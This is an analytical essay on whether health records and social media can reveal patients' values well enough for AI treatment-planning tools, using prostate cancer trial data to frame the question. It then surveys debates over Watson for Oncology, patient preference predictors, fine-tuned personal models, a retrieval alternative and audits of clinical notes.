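# Can Health Records and Social Media Reveal Patients' Values Well Enough for AI Treatment Planning?

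## Treatment choices that depend on what a patient values

A preference-sensitive decision is a choice between medically acceptable treatments in which the better option depends on what the patient cares about. Doctors usually make these decisions by talking with the patient. Several authors have proposed using artificial intelligence to infer what a patient cares about from their health record and what they have posted, liked and written online, especially when the patient is too ill to take part. Judging this proposal requires knowing how a person's values enter a treatment decision.

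Localized prostate cancer, which has not spread beyond the gland, is a well-studied case. Patients can usually choose between surgery to remove the prostate, radiotherapy, and monitoring, in which doctors repeat a blood test and treat only if needed. *Prostate Cancer*, a review from January 2025, reports no consensus on which is best. The strongest evidence comes from ProtecT, a British trial that randomly assigned 1,643 men aged 50 to 69 to one of the three options. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) counted deaths and spread of the disease after a median of 15 years. *Patient-Reported Outcomes 12 Years after Localized Prostate Cancer Treatment*, by Donovan, Hamdy and colleagues, tracked how the same men lived with the side effects.

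| Outcome | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Cancer spread to other parts of the body | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Disease progressed in any way | 25.9% | 10.5% | 11.0% |
| Wore pads for urinary leakage, years 7 to 12 | 9–11% | 18–24% | 3–8% |
| Erections firm enough for intercourse, year 7 | 30% | 18% | 27% |
| Leaked faeces weekly or more, year 12 | 6% | 6% | 12% |

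The differences in deaths are small enough to be due to chance. Surgery and radiotherapy halved the spread of the cancer without measurably lengthening life, and each caused its own harms. The monitoring column includes the 61% of men assigned to monitoring who had surgery or radiotherapy by year 15. In an exploratory analysis, only 3% of the men who stayed on monitoring throughout wore pads.

Two 62-year-old men with the same scan, biopsy and blood results can reasonably choose different treatments. One would lie awake knowing he had left a cancer in place, and sex matters less to him than it once did. He might choose surgery despite a roughly one in four chance of needing incontinence pads. The other has recently remarried and works on building sites, far from a toilet. He would accept a 9% risk of spread instead of 5% to have some more years of normal function, so he might choose monitoring.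 Both understand the evidence, and a better scan would not make them agree.

Donovan and colleagues set no threshold for how large a side effect must be before it counts, so that patients could apply their own priorities. They note that how much urinary leakage bothers someone varies greatly with age, occupation and social life. Loss of function alone also does not explain how much sexual problems affected the men's lives. At year 7, slightly more men in the monitoring group than in the radiotherapy group could have intercourse, yet more of the monitoring group reported that sexual problems had a moderate or severe effect on their lives (37% against 30%).

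These figures are dated, because Hamdy and colleagues recruited their patients before MRI became part of diagnosis. According to *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance*, a review from October 2026, the monitoring results do not transfer directly to today's surveillance of low-risk cancer, since more than a third of the ProtecT men turned out to have intermediate- or high-risk disease. Newer figures would change the odds, but each man would still have to weigh them.

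### Values, treatment preferences, and two ways to learn them

A value is something that matters to a person across many decisions, such as staying sexually active, being rid of a cancer, independence, long life, faith or sparing the family. Wanting monitoring is a treatment preference, a wish for one option in one medical situation. It depends on the man's values, but also on the facts, his circumstances and how his doctor describes the options. If the builder learned that his tumour was aggressive, he might switch to surgery even though his values hadn't changed. Men may also choose monitoring for different reasons, because they prize sexual function, dread hospitals or expect heart disease to kill them first, so nobody can tell from the choice alone which value lay behind it.

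Sometimes a treatment choice reflects the doctor more than the patient. Lamanna and Byrne (2018), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Augment Medical Decision Making?*, reviewed research on treatment choices for localized prostate cancer. Younger men and married men tend to choose aggressive treatment. But in one study the strongest predictor was the specialist: men who saw a urologist mostly chose surgery, and men who saw a radiation oncologist mostly chose radiotherapy. Lamanna and Byrne assume that the doctors persuaded their patients. Some of the men may have gone to a urologist because they already wanted surgery, but a record of only the appointment and the operation doesn't show whether the preference came from the patient or the doctor.

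There are two ways to find out what a patient values. Elicitation means asking the patient, through a conversation, a questionnaire or an exercise with hypothetical choices. For example, a urologist might ask a man how he would feel about wearing pads. Inference means guessing from data created for another purpose, such as using a program to predict the man's answer from old clinic notes.

### When the patient cannot answer

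Asking patients what they value works only if they can answer. Lamanna and Byrne define decision-making capacity as the ability to understand the relevant information, appreciate its significance, reason about the pros and cons of the options, and communicate a decision. Delirium, stroke, injury or mental illness can take this capacity away, sometimes only for days. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, estimate that a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack capacity when key decisions must be made, and that the average in psychiatric wards is 40 to 45%. Ward staff would probably give lower figures because they miss cases. In one study that Lamanna and Byrne cite, health professionals failed to identify incapacity 42% of the time.

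When a patient lacks capacity, a surrogate, usually a relative, decides. Funer and Hempeler set out the order of standards that most ethicists accept for these decisions. The surrogate first follows any wishes the patient expressed. The patient may have recorded them in an advance directive (a document that states future treatment wishes or names a decision-maker) or voiced them during advance care planning (conversations in which a person works out goals for future care). Without such wishes, the surrogate uses substituted judgment, trying to choose what the patient would have chosen based on the patient's values, past choices and remarks. If nobody knows anything about the patient's values, or the patient never had capacity, the surrogate follows the best-interests standard and chooses what would benefit the patient most, judged by what a reasonable person would want.

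Surrogates often have no expressed wishes to follow. Many people never write a directive, and many directives are too vague for the decision at hand or don't apply to it. Relatives then rely on substituted judgment. They are wrong in about a third of cases, and many feel guilt and doubt afterwards. Proponents of computer prediction want it to help when relatives have to make this judgment.

Even a very accurate prediction would rank with substituted judgment in this order, below the patient's own stated wishes. To explain why, Funer and Hempeler cite the philosophers Buchanan and Brock, who called advance directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". A woman who signs a refusal of resuscitation exercises authority over her care, much as she would by refusing in person. If a model predicts the same refusal from her emails, the prediction is only evidence about her, because she has not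 made a decision.

### Health records and digital footprints

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital file of a patient's care. Doctors, nurses and other staff write most of it to treat the patient, hand over to colleagues, bill for their work and document it. Its structured fields hold diagnosis codes, prescriptions, test results, and orders such as code status, which specifies whether staff should attempt resuscitation if the patient's heart stops. The rest is free text, mainly clinicians' notes. Those notes can include a patient's values if a clinician asks about them and types a summary. The record also shows which treatments the patient accepted or declined, but as the prostate studies show, those choices are ambiguous evidence of the patient's values.

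A digital footprint is the record a person leaves online through posts, likes, messages, purchases and browsing. Patients create this record themselves, but they do so for friends, strangers or shops, and it is seldom about medical treatment. Lamanna and Byrne, whose proposed "autonomy algorithm" would combine digital footprints with health records, imagine a patient who never stated her wishes about the end of life but had "liked" the Death with Dignity National Center on social media. If people who like that organization tend to prefer comfort-focused care, she is more likely to prefer it too. The example is hypothetical, and it is unusually easy because the organization is concerned with dying, whereas posts about football, holidays and grandchildren offer no such direct clue.

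### The dispute over Watson for Oncology

In 2019 two ethicists argued over whether medical AI could take patients' values into account. Their example was IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that advised doctors on cancer treatment. *Ethics of medical AI*, by Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, describes how it worked. The program drew clinical details from the patient's record, such as age, type and stage of cancer, test results and other illnesses, and prompted the doctor to check them. Oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained it, and it had access to more than 300 journals and 200 textbooks. It listed recommended treatments in green, treatments to consider in amber and those it advised against in red. It ranked them by "disease-free survival", the chance of surviving without the cancer.

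Rosalind McDougall argued in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* that this threatened shared decision making, in which doctor and patient reach a choice together. The ranking rested on one generic value, whatever the individual wanted, and nothing in the system encouraged doctor or patient to notice that the list contained a value judgment, so they might think the computer had simply found the right answer. In ProtecT, for example, a program that ranked those three options by freedom from disease would put monitoring last, because monitored men keep their cancer and it progresses more often, although they die of it at about the same rate as the others. McDougall wanted patients' values to determine the ranking, and did not think it was enough for patients to bring them in after seeing the list. She called for "value-flexible" AI, the same idea as value-sensitive medical AI, in which the advice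 changes appropriately with the individual patient's values.

In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci raised three objections to McDougall's argument. He held that Watson was machine learning and not AI, but this does little to answer McDougall, because the ranking is generic whichever term is used. He also pointed out that Watson only advises, that doctor and patient still decide, and that doctors ranked options for patients long before computers did. His most relevant objection here was that, although one version of one product might ignore patients' values, the computing power of machine learning and big data makes such systems "particularly well placed" to include them, and better placed than overworked oncologists.

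In *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, McDougall (2019) denied that she had predicted any catastrophe and argued that systems like Watson bring both risks and opportunities for shared decision making. She and Di Nucci disagreed less than their titles suggest, since both held that Watson must take personal values into account.

Di Nucci's case for personalization, however, assumes that the data contain patients' values. More computing power lets a system make more of its inputs, but Watson's inputs were clinical, and tumour stages and blood counts don't show whether a man minds wearing pads. A system would have to ask him or find his values in other data, and Di Nucci wrote of big data in general without specifying where in it they would be. He also closed with a worry that conflicts with his own objection, that including the patient's point of view in the calculation might make the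 advice opaque and no longer purely medical. That danger seems greater when a system infers values than when it asks for them. A patient who has stated a value can check whether the ranking reflects it, but an oncologist looking at a ranking based on inferred values may be unable to tell the trial evidence from the guess about the patient.

In their chapter, Di Nucci and colleagues moved closer to McDougall's position. They wrote that IBM had made a contested goal the default by choosing disease-free survival, and that developers are drawn to goals they can easily quantify. The usual tests of Watson did not address this problem. They measured concordance, which is how often the local oncologists' choice appeared among Watson's green or amber options. Concordance was 96% for lung cancer and 81% for colon cancer in an Indian study, and about 40% in South Korean studies. Rigshospitalet, a hospital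 in Copenhagen, tried the system and decided against it, partly because of poor agreement with its own doctors. But even perfect agreement with doctors would not show whether the advice suited the patient. Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, therefore proposed using value-congruence, a measure from research on patient decision aids of how well the chosen treatment fits the patient's own values. Calculating it requires already knowing those values, which in practice means having asked the patient.

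### How good is "well enough"?

How well records and posts must reveal a patient's values depends on how the resulting guess will be used. The standard is lowest when the guess only prompts a conversation. If an old note mentions that a patient dreaded ending up like her mother, her doctor has a reason to raise the subject, and she can say so if the note is misleading. The standard is higher when the guess informs a relative acting as the patient's surrogate. It has to tell the relative something new and be right often enough to improve the decision, and the relative needs some idea of how far to trust it. The standard is highest when the guess settles a treatment, because nobody will correct it, and an error may lead to an unwanted death or unwanted months on a ventilator.

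Annette Rid and David Wendler drew similar distinctions in 2014 for their patient preference predictor, a model that would predict a patient's choice from the known preferences of similar people. Funer and Hempeler report that Rid and Wendler imagined using it as a discussion aid, as a "weak default" that stands unless the surrogate objects, or as a "strong default" that gives way only to compelling reasons to think it contradicts the patient's values. The weak default is hard to classify as either informing the surrogate or settling the treatment, because if an exhausted relative raises no objection, the prediction in effect determines the treatment.

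When patients can be asked what they value, inferring it from their data is useful for little more than prompting the conversation. In a post on the *Journal of Medical Ethics* blog, Biller-Andorno, Ferrario and Gloeckler hold that values need not be part of the algorithm as long as patients can take an active part in the choice. McDougall's complaint about Watson suggests a qualification, because a program with no place for the patient's values may still rank treatments by someone else's. But the remedy for a man with prostate cancer is to ask him how he feels about incontinence pads and sex, and give the program his answer. Some patients who lack capacity will recover it within days, and if the decision can wait, their doctors can ask them too. For the others, a prediction is an alternative to a relative's substituted judgment or, if there is no relative and no directive, to a best-interests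 decision that may take nothing about the individual into account.

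## Proposals to infer values from data, and the arguments about them

### The patient preference predictor

In *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, Rid and Wendler (2014) made the earliest of the three main proposals, a patient preference predictor (PPP) designed around a survey of the general population, which needs nothing the patient wrote. A representative sample of adults in a region would answer 110 to 130 questions. About 80 cover the respondent's age, sex, race, education, health, mood, social support, religion, politics, valued activities, attitudes to death, and experience of hospitals or of people who have lost capacity. Six cover general goals, such as prolonging life even at reduced quality. The rest ask whether the respondent would want treatment in 10 to 20 imagined situations, and how strongly.

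Some older questionnaires asked whether a person with Alzheimer's disease would want gallbladder surgery, for example, without stating how the patient would fare afterwards. Rid and Wendler thought such answers revealed little, because people accept treatment for its results. Each of their scenarios therefore specifies how impaired the patient's thinking is beforehand, how burdensome and risky the treatment is, what condition it might leave the patient in, how likely each outcome is and how long it would last. The alternative to treatment is always palliative care and death. These features combine in millions of ways, so the designers would have to choose the few situations that are common, difficult and different enough to matter.

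A statistical model would then relate the respondents' characteristics to their answers. Rid and Wendler imagine a 57-year-old woman with a college education who is unconscious after a head injury and has less than a 1% chance of ever reasoning, remembering and communicating again. Her doctors would enter her characteristics and situation, and the model would return the probability that she would want treatment. Her family would also learn from that number how likely the prediction is to be wrong, which Rid and Wendler admit could add to the family's distress.

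The survey planned for the PPP covers religion, valued activities and fear of dying, although critics usually describe the PPP as demographic. When doctors use it, the patient can't fill in the questionnaire, so a relative has to answer for her. Rid and Wendler concede that families may not know how much she feared suffering at the end of life, or may attribute their own religious feeling to her. The answers closest to her values are therefore less reliable than her age, sex and race, which are easy to establish. Recruitment is also a problem because people who refuse to think about incapacity and death may decline the survey, which would leave the model with the least data on them. They are also the least likely to have left instructions, so they most need its predictions.

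### The autonomy algorithm

Lamanna and Byrne would replace survey answers with choices that patients really made. In their example, brain cancer has left a patient unable to speak, and risky surgery might restore his speech. Developers would gather the health records of people who faced a similarly risky operation for brain cancer but could still communicate a decision because their tumours were elsewhere. The inputs would be each person's age, marital status, ethnicity, past consultations, treatments, side effects, tests, recorded wishes and earlier medical choices. A machine-learning program would find patterns linking these inputs to the decision about surgery. It would then use the patient's own record, and his social media profile if available, to estimate the probability that he would choose the operation.

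Conventional studies of treatment choice test a few predictors that the researchers thought of in advance, and they require someone to read and code the records. The autonomy algorithm could search everything in the record, and developers could apply the same method to each new decision. But the patients in the example who could speak were not deciding whether to get their speech back, a difficulty that Lamanna and Byrne do not discuss. Someone might accept a high risk of death to talk to his children again but refuse the same risk for any other benefit.

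Lamanna and Byrne acknowledge "two strong assumptions", that the software can access the whole population's records and that it can interpret them. Interpretation is a smaller obstacle now than in 2018, because language models can process clinicians' free text. Access is still a legal and political question. The proposal also depends on recorded choices reflecting what patients wanted, and the prostate cancer study casts doubt on that because the type of specialist a man saw predicted his treatment. An algorithm trained on those data would confidently predict surgery for any man who sees a urologist, which Lamanna and Byrne call "a bug and not a feature".

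This bug would be hard to detect. The predictions would usually match what happened, so the algorithm could score well on a test that counted matches by reproducing the doctors' influence. Deleting the doctor's specialty from the data might not help, because the clinic, the tests ordered and the wording of the notes could all reveal it. Lamanna and Byrne add a case with worse consequences, in which patients who understand health information poorly tend to choose a less effective treatment. The algorithm then predicts that choice for the next such patient, and doctors who act on the prediction strengthen the pattern in the data.

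Their argument for adding social media relies on personality. They cite research in which Facebook likes predicted personality traits, and other research in which personality predicted preferences about end-of-life care, and infer that likes would help predict those preferences. But the resulting correlation can be much weaker than either of the two it depends on. Suppose likes correlate at 0.5 with some trait, and the trait correlates at 0.3 with refusing life support. If the trait is the only connection between them, likes correlate with refusal at 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and account for about 2% of the variation in it. These numbers are invented, but they show why predicting personality well does not mean predicting medical choices well.

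### The personalized patient preference predictor

Philosophers objected that the PPP would decide about one person by looking at others. Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, compares this to a court sentencing an offender partly by the reoffending rate of his racial group. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, responded to this objection in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) by proposing the P4, a predictor built from the patient's own material.

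The P4 starts from a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller collection of text written by or about one patient. This adjusts the numbers inside the model so that its output shifts towards the patterns in that text. When the patient loses capacity, her doctors or relatives describe the medical situation to the model and ask what she would want. Earp and colleagues hope it will predict which treatment she would prefer, how she would want others to make the decision (for instance, how much her family should be involved), and how certain and how strong these preferences are.

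They also propose giving some material more influence than the rest. During fine-tuning, the model can train for more epochs, or complete passes, on medically relevant text, such as health records and questionnaire answers, than on a purchase history. Text used in five passes has five times as many chances to change the model as text used in one. But someone must decide beforehand which sources get the extra passes, and a record full of blood results may reveal less about a woman's values than one email to her sister.

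Earp and colleagues describe five versions, which differ in their training data.

| What the model trains on | How the patient's values would get into the data |
|---|---|
| Emails, blogs, social media posts, past treatment decisions, transcribed consultations | Inference from material that mostly served another purpose |
| Answers to questions about hypothetical treatments | Elicitation: the patient answers in advance |
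| Choices in experiments or games that force trade-offs | Elicitation: the patient chooses in advance |
| Answers from relatives and others close to the patient | Other people's reports of the patient |
| Any of these, on a base model trained on population surveys or health records | As above, with other people's preferences added |

Like an advance directive, a P4 trained on questionnaires or choice experiments requires the patient to take part while she still can. Only training a P4 on emails, posts and records tests whether people's existing data reveal enough about their values.

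In 2024 nobody had built a personalized patient preference predictor. Earp and colleagues pointed to language models fine-tuned on the writings of three of the co-authors, or of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that imitated those writers' style and arguments. They also cited models that predicted people's film ratings and survey answers, but acknowledged that it is "no small leap" from films to life and death.

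### Writing like a person and choosing like her

Earp and colleagues reasoned that because the main function of language models is prediction, a model with good enough data should be able to predict medical preferences too. Sharadin finds this inference absurd, since models of the atmosphere also make predictions, yet no amount of data would enable one to predict whether a patient wants resuscitation. In Sharadin's view, training a model to predict the next token gives no particular reason to expect it to predict medical choices. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, restates the objection, arguing that producing text that resembles a person's is a different task from predicting what she would choose.

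The atmospheric comparison goes too far. Weather data contain nothing about anyone's wishes, whereas language models train on many passages in which people explain what they want and why. If a patient wrote often about illness and dependence, predicting her text would partly involve predicting her choices. But most people write about other things. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards every correctly predicted token, and far more tokens come from greetings, jokes and dinner arrangements than from remarks about ventilators. A model could therefore imitate a woman's emails perfectly and still have no basis for predicting her wishes when her doctors ask about life support. The Dennett model is weak evidence for the same reason, since Dennett published arguments throughout his career and few patients have published any about their own treatment.

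Sharadin's other technical objection is that a language model's answer can depend on how the question is worded. Differences in politeness, punctuation or vocabulary can change the answer, and fine-tuning can change which wordings work. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, observe that nobody would rely on a human surrogate who was for or against life support depending on how a doctor phrased the question. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, reply that framing sways people too, and that developers can test many wordings and combine the results. Combining results would make the output more consistent but would not make it correct. If half the wordings produced "treat" and half "do not treat", the family should be told that the model has no usable prediction.

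Earp and colleagues think such doubts call for a prototype, and they quote another commentator, Lukas Meier: "let's build them and find out". Starke and Jox have since helped to build a preliminary one, using other machine-learning methods. Experiments can show how often a predictor is right, but they are less able to settle Marchegiani's main argument, which concerns where a correct answer comes from.

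### Marchegiani's dilemma

According to Marchegiani, a P4 must come close to what the patient would have chosen, and must do so on the basis of the patient's own expressed beliefs and values. The second requirement separates it from the PPP. She argues that if the digital footprint contains evidence of the preference, the P4 is unnecessary because doctors and relatives can examine that evidence directly. If it doesn't, she argues, the P4 is unhelpful because the model fills the gap with patterns from its original training on other people's text.

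She illustrates this with Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash. Life support might save her, but she would be completely paralysed. A month earlier, in a long online chat with a close friend about a right-to-die case, Alice wrote that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, with severe brain damage, and "hooked to a machine". A P4 trained on this chat might correctly report that she would refuse life support. Her family would learn more from reading the chat itself, because they could see that it was recent, private and serious. Fine-tuning typically strips out the date, the recipient and the tone, so the model gives a bitter joke the same weight as a considered view.

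Now suppose that Alice never wrote about illness, religion or dying. The P4 would still produce an answer, which might rest on a correlation in the base model, such as one between ordering Chinese takeaways, watching horror films and refusing life support. Even if the answer were right, it would come from the kind of group generalization the P4 was supposed to avoid. It would also be more misleading than a PPP's answer. A family knows that the PPP uses statistics about other people, but they are told that the P4 was trained on Alice's own data, and it may even imitate her voice. Marchegiani holds that no current technique can reliably trace a fine-tuned model's answer back to a particular message.

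The most realistic case, in her view, is mixed evidence. Alice belonged for most of her life to a church that taught that withdrawing life support from paralysed people is a sin, and she repeated this teaching in many posts and messages. Recently she told a friend that she had begun to doubt it, but she kept expressing the old view to her family because she feared their judgment. A fine-tuned model tends to reproduce whatever appears most often, so years of messages expressing the old view would outweigh a few recent doubts. Training the model more times on important sources would not help, because both views appear in private messages to people close to her.

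Earp and colleagues treat the fallback on the base model as a technical problem. Developers choose how much of the model to update and for how many passes, and these choices determine how far the patient's data override the original training. But stronger fine-tuning can only amplify what is in the patient's data. It might help when a patient plainly stated an unusual view that the base model would otherwise outweigh, though it can't reveal Alice's view on life support if she never expressed one.

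### The patient preference retriever

Marchegiani's alternative, the Patient Preference Retriever, searches the patient's emails, messages and posts and shows the relevant passages. Software first divides the text into short passages and labels each with its date, source and other details. A second program turns every passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The clinician types in the decision, and a language model rewrites it as two opposed statements, such as "I want to be kept alive with severe brain damage" and "I do not want to be kept alive with severe brain damage". The system converts these into vectors too and retrieves the passages closest to each. The family and doctors then see the patient's own words in two groups, for and against treatment, with dates and links to the originals.

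If the footprint contains nothing relevant, the retriever may return nothing, or passages that are clearly irrelevant. A family can recognize this failure, which is an advantage over a confident guess. But retrieval also puts privacy at risk, because verbatim messages might reveal an affair or the secrets of a friend who never agreed to the search. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could review the results before the family sees them.

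However, the retriever is less neutral than it looks. In Marchegiani's sample output for Alice, the passages suggesting that she might not have wanted life-sustaining treatment include her registration as an organ donor. Registering to donate organs after death is no sign of wanting to die sooner. Placing the registration in that group is an interpretation, and an anxious relative skimming the list could miss the mistake. Vector search also handles negation poorly, because two sentences that differ only by a "not" often receive similar vectors. Sorting the passages into for and against would therefore require something other than vector similarity. Marchegiani offers her design only as an outline, and mentions that a language model could judge relevance instead. The family can at least check the results against the quotations.

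### Weak clues and long prompts

The dilemma is less clear-cut when there is plenty of evidence but each piece is weak. Suppose that Alice never mentioned life support, but over ten years she left a job rather than accept an assistant, complained whenever anyone helped her after an operation, wrote that she could not bear to live like her paralysed uncle, and said more than once how much she valued being able to run. No single piece of this evidence would justify turning off a ventilator, but all of it together might.

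Suppose she is equally likely to want or refuse life support, and each clue is 1.5 times as likely to come from someone who would refuse it as from someone who would accept it. One clue raises the probability of refusal from 50% to 60%. Ten independent clues multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and raise the probability to 98%. But if all ten remarks date from one miserable month after her operation, they may amount to little more than a single clue, and the probability should stay near 60%. A model that treated them as independent would be far too confident that she would refuse.

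Marchegiani could reply that her category of relevant data already includes such clues, and her retriever's sample output does contain weak ones, such as a line about the importance of Alice's faith. But the retriever searches for passages that resemble a statement about severe brain damage, so it may miss a complaint about being helped in the shower. It also leaves the family to combine the clues, and people are poor at weighing dozens of weak clues. A statistical model might do better if it had learned from many people how strongly disliking help is associated with refusing life support.

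That proviso blurs the distinction between individual evidence and population patterns, on which the dilemma depends. Inferring what Alice's own remarks imply about life support requires knowledge of other people. Her sister would reason in a similar way, using a lifetime's experience of what proudly independent people tend to want. So relying on general patterns doesn't by itself disqualify a prediction. Marchegiani's stronger objection is that a fine-tuned P4 hides whether a conclusion came from Alice's remarks or from her taste in films. She also accepts that accuracy without direct evidence is an empirical question, and asks researchers to compare any P4 with the retriever as well as with human surrogates. The comparison with the retriever is fair, and it sets a higher standard than a comparison with relatives working from memory.

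Her argument also depends on a technical claim that is now partly out of date. Earp and colleagues had cited research in which language models predicted the survey answers of about 1,000 people from long interviews with them. Marchegiani objects that those models had the interview transcript in the prompt, the text a user supplies along with the question, and that years of digital footprint would probably be too long for a prompt. Earp and colleagues had preferred fine-tuning partly because it could handle much more text. But in 2024 Google already offered a model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, that accepted a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. Someone who types 500 words a day produces about 180,000 a year, so four years of their own writing would fit. A whole adult life of messages, with other people's replies, web pages and medical notes, would still be too long, but a search like Marchegiani's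 could first select the passages worth including. Even when the text fits, the model might not use all of it well.

Marchegiani makes a strong case against fine-tuning on undated text, but several of her objections are much weaker against a language model that reasons over passages retrieved into its prompt and cites them. Each message can keep its date and recipients, so the model can take into account that Alice's doubts about her church came later than her professions of faith, and that she confided them to a friend while hiding them from her family. The model can also quote the messages behind its answer, and relatives can look them up.

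Earp and colleagues have moved in this direction. In 2024 they wrote that perhaps the most important advance would be a P4 that could identify the statements behind its predictions, and that a mix of methods might be necessary. Their 2026 response imagines a P4 whose explanation cites an email of June 6, 1990, in which John told Jack that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, like Jack's father. A system that only produced plausible text could invent such an email. If the P4 retrieved the email instead, the family could verify it, and the P4 would already have the central feature of Marchegiani's design.

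### Directives as acts

Some critics hold that even a perfectly accurate predictor would not fully respect the patient's autonomy. Starke and Jox argue that respect requires understanding the patient's reasons, and that only another autonomous person can fully give that respect. Earp and colleagues suspect a double standard. If a grandfather told his family that he wanted no treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, they could honour his wish without knowing his reasons, and nobody would accuse them of disrespect. This example answers the demand for reasons when the wish is known, but the P4's output is a guess about the wish, and knowing the patient's reasons is one of the few ways to check whether that guess applies to circumstances the patient never discussed.

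Buchanan and Brock's view of directives as acts of will, which Funer and Hempeler adopt, gives a firmer basis for ranking predictions below directives. This matters most when the two conflict. For example, a man might have signed a directive last year asking for every treatment, while a model trained on ten years of his emails estimates a 90% chance that he would refuse. On this view, the directive settles the matter even if it seems out of character, whereas the emails might outweigh it if it were only evidence of his wishes. Funer and Hempeler add that a directive is normally better evidence as well, because it records a preference the patient actually formed, while a model estimates one the patient may never have had.

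Under this argument, predictions can still be useful when there is no directive, since a daughter's guess about her father isn't his act either. Funer and Hempeler accept that predictors may help in such cases, but they want developers to put at least as much effort into tools that help people plan ahead. Earp and colleagues answer that advance care planning has had limited uptake despite decades of promotion, and they cite a review that found no evidence that planning makes care more likely to match patients' goals. Low uptake is a reason to have something for patients who did not plan, but it doesn't show how well a P4 would serve them.

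Messages to friends and relatives fall between an act of self-determination and mere evidence of a preference. According to Marchegiani, the philosopher Marco Annoni requires that the patient expressed the preference through "some specific act of self-determination". Marchegiani suggests that her retriever could uncover such acts, such as when a person decides to become an organ donor during a long exchange of texts with a friend. That person clearly made a decision, but it is less clear that they meant to instruct anyone, because people often reach conclusions in conversation without intending to bind doctors. A message telling a sister "don't let them put me on a machine" is much closer to an instruction, while a "like", a purchase or a model's prediction is not one.

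Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) make some concessions in their reply to Annoni, *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*. They write, as quoted by Funer and Hempeler, that respect for autonomy is "not simply reducible to mere preference satisfaction" but "exists on a spectrum". The spectrum follows the order of standards for surrogates, so a P4's prediction ranks below a directive but above a best-interests decision. This is a sensible answer to the view that a prediction must either fully respect autonomy or have nothing to do with it. It also makes the P4's moral standing depend on whether a given answer came from the patient's values. A family can judge that if it sees the messages, but it can't tell where on the spectrum the answer lies if a fine-tuned model gives only a conclusion.

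Starke and Jox doubt that the family would remain in charge. Once a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) had proved more accurate than relatives, they argue, nobody would feel able to overrule it, and "the P4 will decide, not the surrogate". Earp and colleagues propose keeping its use optional, counseling families that its output is one piece of evidence, and leaving people responsible for the decision. They concede that families may still feel pressure to defer, and want small controlled studies to measure this pressure before the predictor is used more widely.

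### Predicting a choice or serving a value

The philosopher Ben Schwan asked whether a P4 should predict the choice the patient would actually make or the choice that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues favor the choice that fits her values. They describe a patient who would have refused intravenous medicine because of a morbid fear of needles. Now that she is unconscious, they argue, doctors should not withhold the medicine because of that fear.

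The example is persuasive, but the answer makes the P4 harder to test. Earp and colleagues plan to give competent people hypothetical scenarios and compare their choices with the model's predictions. Those choices may reflect fear, weakness of will or a passing mood. If a woman declines a ventilator and the model predicts that she would accept one, the model may be wrong, or its developers may say that it has identified her deeper values better than she did. Unless they decide in advance which choices to set aside, and on what grounds, they could explain away any failure.

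One suggested use avoids much of this difficulty. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style proposed that a P4 could draft an advance directive while the person still has capacity, and Earp and colleagues welcome the idea. The person would correct and sign the draft, making the directive her own decision rather than a prediction. Sharadin's moral objection applies more strongly here than to predictions for an unconscious patient. He warns that a system rewarded for accurate predictions may do well by nudging people towards preferences that are easier to predict. The system cannot influence an unconscious patient's past wishes, but a healthy person reading a fluent draft in her own style might sign views that she would not have reached by herself.

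## What audits of health records find about patients' values

An algorithm can learn a patient's values from her health record only if someone recorded them there. Both the autonomy algorithm and the P4 would draw on these records. Researchers who audit records, usually to improve end-of-life care, have counted how often clinicians record what patients care about. Some have also compared the entries with what patients say when asked.

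### What clinicians write down

*Exploring the Patient's Lifeworld* (Suresh, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), a study from Johns Hopkins, is the closest reading of ordinary notes. It examined 570 notes that doctors wrote in 2017 when admitting adults to hospital, mostly to general medical wards. The researchers chose admission notes because these tend to give the fullest account of a patient's history and circumstances. Two coders marked every detail about the patient's life outside the illness. They found 840 details in total, with at least one in 60% of the notes.

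Family accounted for 41% of the details, work or education for 32%, and the patient's home for 21%. "Lives alone" is a typical entry. Only 1.9% described what the patient thought, felt or hoped for, and five entries (0.6%) concerned goals or priorities. With only five such entries, more than 99% of the notes contained no goal or priority. One of the five reads "And back driving!" and another describes a woman's distress over legal proceedings. The most useful describes a patient's continued independence as "of substantial importance to her".

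The other details could still help a predictor, since a man who looks after his grandchildren every day may have a reason to want to live longer. But most are the kind of background fact that Rid and Wendler's survey would collect with a few questions, so a model trained on them would be more like the PPP than a description of one person's values.

The study covered only one hospital, and documentation may have changed since 2017. The coders looked for details of patients' lives outside the illness, not wishes about treatment, which doctors often record in a separate note after a conversation about goals of care. The result shows how little a typical admission note contributes, but the rest of the record may hold more.

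In *What are you afraid of?*, Caven, Lewin and colleagues (2025) reviewed the whole charts of 101 people with cancer on general medical wards at two Canadian teaching hospitals. These patients' doctors had more reason to ask about values. Code status appeared in 85.2% of the charts, but only 46.5% showed that a clinician had talked with the patient or family about at least one of their hopes, worries, goals, fears or wishes. Specialist involvement made a large difference. All 32 patients who received palliative care had such a conversation on file, compared with 15 of the other 69 (22%).

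These charts recorded decisions about resuscitation much more often than the reasons for them. One caregiver told the Canadian team, "I don't think anyone has ever talked about values." As with the choice of monitoring for prostate cancer, a resuscitation order alone doesn't show which value lay behind it, so a model can't predict from the order whether a patient who refused resuscitation would accept dialysis or a feeding tube.

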